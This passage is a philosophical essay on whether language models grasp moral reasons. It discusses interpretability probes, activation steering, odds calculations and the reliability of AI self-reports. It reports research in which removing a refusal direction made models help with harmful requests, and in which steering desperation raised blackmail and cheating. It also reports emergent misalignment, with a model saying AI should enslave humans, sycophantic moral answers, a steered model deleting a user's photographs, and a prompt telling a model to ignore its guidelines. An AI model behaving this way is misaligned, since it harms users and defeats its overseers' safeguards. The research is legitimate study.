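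*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes like this on three small models from Ai2, one for each of six kinds of moral concern that some psychologists regard as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one concern from matched neutral sentences. The paper then measured the angles between the six probes' directions. The directions would nearly coincide if the models represented only that a sentence is about morality in general, and would be at right angles if the models represented the six concerns as unrelated.

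The average cosine between the directions for two of the six concerns was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. For a comparable set of non-moral concepts, it was 0.013, or about 89 degrees. So the models distinguished the six concerns but also represented something the concerns share. Reblitz-Richardson admits that this may be emotional intensity rather than morality.

He also examined dilemmas. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The direction for dilemmas of this kind was partly a combination of the directions for care and authority, but most of it was not. He infers that the models represent moral tension and not just a judgement they have already made. That seems premature, because his probes only distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences. They don't show whether a model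 can tell which concern matters more, or even whether it distinguishes keeping a promise from breaking one.

Any probe may also detect information that the model never uses. For example, it might detect the first letter of the daughter's name, although the letter has no effect on the verdict. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to alter it. In the two-number example, they could remove the part that indicates betrayal by changing (3, 1) to (0, 1), then let the model finish its computation and see whether its verdict changes. They should compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction, since any damage to a network may change its answers. They should also check that the altered model can still do arithmetic.

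Researchers can use the twin cases from earlier tests for a more precise version. They run a model on the case where the father has released the carer from her promise, and save its activations. They then run it on the case where he hasn't, and replace some of its activations with the saved ones. If the verdict changes from silence to telling, the activations they replaced carry the information that he released her, and the model uses it. Replacing the activations that carry the day of the week should have no effect. If the model also changes its reasons and stops hiding the diagnosis in the family summary, the information affects more than the choice of a word such as "wrong".

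Altering a direction can also show that a model relies on something cruder than a moral judgement. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied several chat models and found in each a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused requests. When they removed it, the models helped with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. A model that refuses because of such a direction is sensitive to something, but we can't tell from the direction alone whether the model has identified a good reason to refuse.

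A model's moral judgements can also be unstable even when researchers can read moral concepts from its internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers could detect the basic moral concerns especially well in models' middle layers, but it also describes work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model may therefore represent loyalty clearly and still use that representation to produce answers that please the user.

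### Emotion concepts and spreading misconduct

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Strengthening the desperation direction made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task, and strengthening the calm direction made it less likely to do so. The researchers call these states functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything.

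Lazar asks whether such findings would support sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement depends on emotion. They would if altering directions for sympathy or guilt changed what a model judged to be wrong, and did so in the right cases. The findings about desperation instead show that an emotion-like state can influence whether a model does what it shouldn't. People, too, do things in desperation that they still believe are wrong. To test whether desperation also changes a model's judgement, researchers could strengthen that state and ask the model both to act and to judge the same act. If only its conduct changed, desperation would have weakened its motivation without changing its moral judgement.

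Training can also change much more of a model's behavior than its developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't warn them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. But when the researchers asked the trained model unrelated questions, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind.

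The researchers then trained another copy on the same code, but in these examples the users asked for the flawed code for a class on computer security. This time the misconduct did not spread. Since the assistant no longer wronged the user, this result suggests that the model represents secretly supplying bad code and giving cruel advice as similar in a morally relevant way.

As with training on advice, the model may have adopted a character instead of learning a lesson about reasons. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this in a 2025 study of the same effect. They identified a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misconduct. Someone who plays a villain well has to know a good deal about what villains do, so a model playing one may still know right from wrong. The training may have changed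 which character's conduct the model produces without changing what it understands.

### Agreement between separately trained models

If two people who have never met solve a problem in the same way, they may both have understood it. Lazar asks what it would mean if models trained by different means came to represent moral concepts similarly. Researchers can look for such similarity by comparing the relations between the directions that represent concepts in each network. For example, they can check whether betrayal lies closer to cheating than to injury in both. They can't compare the directions themselves, because the first activation in one network need not correspond to the first activation in another.

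Reblitz-Richardson found similar relations in all three of his models, but one laboratory had made all of them from comparable text. He thinks the structure he found reflects the statistics of that text. Two students who give the same explanation after reading the same textbook don't confirm what it says. To learn more, researchers would have to vary what the models have in common:

| What the models share | What might explain their agreement |
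|---|---|
| Much of the same text | The text |
| Human authors, but from societies that had little contact | Human nature, or moral facts |
| No human text, only a need to cooperate | The demands of cooperation, or moral facts |

Agreement in the second row would be more impressive than agreement in the first, but Street would expect it, since all human societies share an evolutionary history. The third row would involve agents that learn in a simulated world and never read anything people wrote. If they came to treat promises as binding, human opinion would not explain it. Naturalists who think moral facts are largely facts about how beings can live together might accept this as evidence that the agents had discovered moral facts. Other realists would still have to show that rewards for cooperation alone hadn't produced the result.

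Researchers could check this by building a second simulated world with different rewards, in which agents, like male lions, did best by killing their rivals' young. If those agents came to treat the killing as required, and no amount of reflection changed this, their judgements would depend on the rewards, just as Street thinks ours depend on what helped our ancestors to reproduce. If they rejected the killing even though it was rewarded, the rewards alone could not explain their judgement.

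## Weighing the results against each position

If simulated agents refused to kill rivals' young even when killing would have benefited them, someone who thinks grasping is a set of abilities would count that as evidence of grasping. But it need not persuade someone who thinks grasping is a conscious experience, because agents that feel nothing might behave the same way. The value of a result therefore depends on what each position leads us to expect.

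| Grasping as | What the position predicts for an artificial system | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| A set of abilities | A system that can explain and apply moral reasons in new cases grasps them. A mere copier will fail as the cases get stranger. | Finding that the abilities usually come apart, and so don't form a single capacity |
| Perception | With suitable sensors and training, a system can pick out wrong acts in unedited scenes by the features that make them wrong. | Finding that systems which detect harm, theft and lies perfectly can't sort wrong acts from others until someone teaches them a principle |
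| Conscious experience | A system that feels nothing grasps nothing, even if all its answers are right. | No behaviour would |
| Self-legislation | A system may keep every promise, but only because its makers and its training determine that it does. | No behaviour would, on the strict Kantian version |
| Judgement beyond rules | Every program will misjudge cases with exceptions that nobody has listed. | A program that judges such cases as well as thoughtful people do |
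| Non-computable insight | People reliably answer some class of moral questions that no program can. | A program that answers them equally well, once someone has said which questions they are |

### Which positions tests can refute

The last two positions predict a limit on performance, so tests can refute them. The prediction about unlisted exceptions already looks doubtful, because Claude and Gemini can often tell when a rule deserves an exception, although nobody gave them a complete list. The prediction about non-computable insight has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has specified which questions require such insight. Whatever a program gets right, a defender can say that the crucial questions are different ones.

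If grasping is conscious experience or self-legislation, a system could perform perfectly without grasping anything. That doesn't make these positions false. A perfect forgery looks like the original painting, and there is still a fact about who painted it, which people have to establish by other means. But anyone who holds such a position should not treat a model's mistakes as support for it, because if betraying the patient's secret is evidence that the assistant program feels nothing, keeping the secret must be at least slight evidence that it feels something.

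Perception falls on both sides of this divide, because contentful moral perception requires experience and the attentional theory does not.

Some arguments from feeling do predict mistakes. Rodogno's argument, for example, implies that we should expect a machine without emotions to misjudge when anger is appropriate. If a machine judged this well, either Rodogno would be wrong or the machine would have emotions, and we could tell which only if we already knew whether it had emotions.

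### Updating the odds

For the positions that tests bear on, we can calculate how much a result should change someone's mind. The rule is to multiply the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the system understands ÷ probability of the result if it copies)

The figures below are only illustrative. Suppose we start at even odds between understanding and copying. A system that understands would pass a new-case test with probability 0.9, and one that copies would pass with probability 0.6, since human writing covers so many cases. A pass multiplies the odds in favor of understanding by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

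A restricted-data experiment, which withholds moral writing from a model's training, could be much more informative. Suppose the model still learns quickly to apply the word "wrong" to new cases. If the probability of that result is 0.5 given understanding and 0.05 given copying, the result multiplies the odds of understanding versus copying by ten.

| Evidence so far | Odds of understanding | Probability |
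|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One new-case test passed | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Two passed | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Three passed | 3.375 to 1 | 77% |
| Three passed, and the restricted-data result | 33.75 to 1 | 97% |

The last row overstates what the restricted-data experiment could show. Researchers would have to train a special model for it, so the result would be weaker evidence about a commercial model trained without those restrictions.

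A system fails a new-case test with probability 0.1 if it understands and 0.4 if it copies, so a failure divides the odds that it understands by four. One failure after three passes would lower the probability of understanding from 77% to 46%. Failing the restricted-data test would only roughly halve the odds, because even a system capable of understanding has a 50% chance of failing it.

The starting odds also matter. Someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 against understanding would put its probability at about 3% after three passes, and at 25% once the restricted-data result is added.

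All this assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system understands or copies, passing one test makes it no more likely to pass another. Real tests rarely are. If all three cases concern promises obtained by deception, for example, a copier that has learned the usual thing to say about such promises will probably pass all three.

In the extreme case, any system that passes one test passes the others, so the second and third passes add no evidence and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. In a milder case, a system that has passed one test passes each later one with probability 0.95 if it understands and 0.85 if it copies. Three passes multiply the odds by 1.5 × (0.95 ÷ 0.85)², or about 1.87, which gives a 65% probability that the system understands, instead of 77%. Ten independent passes would raise the odds to about 58 to 1, while ten perfectly correlated ones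 would leave them at 1.5 to 1. A tester with time for ten cases should therefore make them as different as possible and include some that don't involve promises.

None of this has to change the probability that the system is conscious. If it would keep the patient's secret with probability 0.9 whether or not it was conscious, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and even a thousand kept secrets would leave the probability of consciousness where it was. Suppose someone thinks that grasping requires both understanding and consciousness, and gives the system a 10% chance of being conscious. Even if they are 97% sure that it understands, the probability that it grasps anything can't exceed 10%. A computational functionalist could object that evidence that a system carries out the right computation is also evidence that it is conscious. The ratio would then differ from 1, but only if we assume a theory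 of consciousness that other people reject.

### The gaming problem

The assistant program might tell the patient that it feels bound by its promise and would be ashamed to break it. From a person, this would be some evidence of moral feeling. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain why it is much weaker evidence from a language model, in an Aeon essay that York University's YFile (2023) reproduces. A model's training text contains many people's descriptions of their feelings and shows which ones others find believable, so the model can produce convincing descriptions without feeling anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and stress that it doesn't require any intent to deceive. For example, if a model's rewards depend on users' satisfaction, it may learn to talk about its feelings because users like that.

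Animals don't raise the same problem, because an injured animal that nurses a wound isn't imitating descriptions of pain it has read. But physical signs also stop being good evidence of pain when someone designs them to resemble human ones. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors that makes a pained face when someone presses on it, and nobody takes the expression as a sign that the robot feels pain.

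Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, concludes that a model's trained denials of consciousness are no better evidence than trained affirmations. She searched training data for the phrase "as an AI language model". It was absent from one large collection of general text and appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in another, but more than 2,000 times per billion in a set of example dialogues that developers had chosen for post-training. A small model with this kind of post-training denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst studied only very small models, but *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that reports from GPT, Claude and Gemini models also depended heavily on the prompt.

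Checking whether a model is lying doesn't solve the problem either. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models whether they were sentient, then used classifiers trained on the models' activations to estimate what the models took to be true. The models denied sentience, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. But a model can sincerely repeat what it has read about language models and still be wrong about itself.

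### What would make a self-report better evidence

Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a self-report as evidence of the state it describes. The word "I" must refer to the system producing the report, and the report must depend on that state. Researchers can test the second condition by changing the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes noticed and named the concept.

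Such experiments can be misread. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) warns that an insertion can make small models more inclined to say yes to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Testers therefore need control questions to which the right answer is no.

Conversely, a model's failure to report a state isn't evidence that the state is absent. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, strengthened a direction in models' activations that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. In at least 80% of trials, Qwen2.5-32B then chose to delete a user's photographs rather than switch on a desk lamp, compared with at most 29% when he strengthened a direction for sadness. Yet when he asked the model what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials. A probe could read the state from its activations, and two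 smaller models learned to report it after extra training. Nobody knows whether the state hurts, but it affected the model's choices even though the model didn't report it.

A test for moral force could use the same method:

1. Find an internal state that keeps the assistant program to its promise when breaking it would pay.
2. Strengthen or weaken that state without changing the text the program reads.
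3. See whether its reports of feeling bound become stronger or weaker too.
4. Repeat the test with a random direction that disrupts the program's output equally.
5. Show the unaltered program the answers it gave while altered, to check that it isn't just inferring its state from its own words.

Researchers should also have the program describe a fictional carer's sense of duty, for comparison. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes an experiment in which disabling part of a model's internal processing made its vivid first-person accounts of experience flat and mechanical. Its accounts of other characters' experiences also went flat, so the change may have concerned how it wrote about feelings in general. If the program's reports passed all these checks, they would be good evidence of a state that functions as a commitment. Concluding that the program also feels something would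 require a theory of consciousness.

Another approach is to remove from the training text the reports that a model could copy. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness* proposes this for consciousness, and estimates the computing cost for a large enough model at $3 million to $30 million. One commenter doubts that it would work, because a thoroughly filtered model wouldn't understand the questions. Another, who is already training smaller models, plans to avoid the word "consciousness" and look for peculiar human intuitions instead, such as the thought that two people might see colours differently without ever finding out. The proposal also suggests a control, which is to filter a different concept, such as love, from a second model's training text. If both concepts reappeared equally easily, the result would show how well models reconstruct missing ideas, but would be little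 evidence of experience. The same control would suit a test of a model whose training text never mentioned guilt or a sense of duty.

The Ethics Blog (2025) recommends combining many kinds of indicator, from a system's architecture to its social behaviour. This is sensible as long as the indicators don't all come from the same human writing. Ten heartfelt statements about duty, for example, are as correlated as ten cases about deceptive promises, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

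### Whether other people would pass

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that how a speaker came to talk as it does can justify believing a carer and not the program, even though people also learn the words for guilt and duty from others, and a carer may say how bound she feels because the hospital expects it. A toy says "hello" because its makers knew that children would hear a greeting, so the word is no evidence that the toy means to greet anyone. A language model's words likewise resemble ours because training selected for that resemblance for the sake of readers. Children sometimes mimic too, but a child who cries or shouts "no" is normally expressing unhappiness or reluctance that she already feels.

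Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we can't infer consciousness from a language model's words as we would from a person's, which leaves open whether the models are conscious. They say the argument would no longer apply to models that learned mainly by interacting with the world. Post-training that rewards correct answers or successful actions is a step in that direction, although they think mimicry still explains most of what current models do.

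This justifies asking for different evidence from people and machines, but not using a stricter definition of grasping for machines. Many people wouldn't meet the stricter definitions. Semler doubts that most people have the deep, integrated understanding of moral life that some philosophers require of moral agents, since even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views coherent. Lazar concedes that people are rarely coherent, but notes that institutions and other people hold them to account. That is a good reason to demand more coherence from a machine before trusting it with patients, but not to say that an equally incoherent carer understands her promise and the machine doesn't.

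People's explanations of their own conduct are also unreliable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that people can give plausible but invented accounts of their mental processes, and fail to notice when someone has swapped the outcome of a choice they made. The carer may say she kept quiet out of respect for the patient when she really wanted to avoid a scene. If a gap between stated and actual reasons shows that a model doesn't grasp the promise, it shows the same about her. Testers can make the comparison fair by giving carers the same twin cases and scoring them the same way. They could then use the carers' error rates to judge how much a machine's errors should count against it.

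Consciousness is different, because no test score could show that the carer has it. But each of us knows that we are conscious ourselves, and the carer resembles us in her body, her brain and the way she learned to talk. The program resembles us mainly in what it writes, and its training was designed to produce that resemblance.
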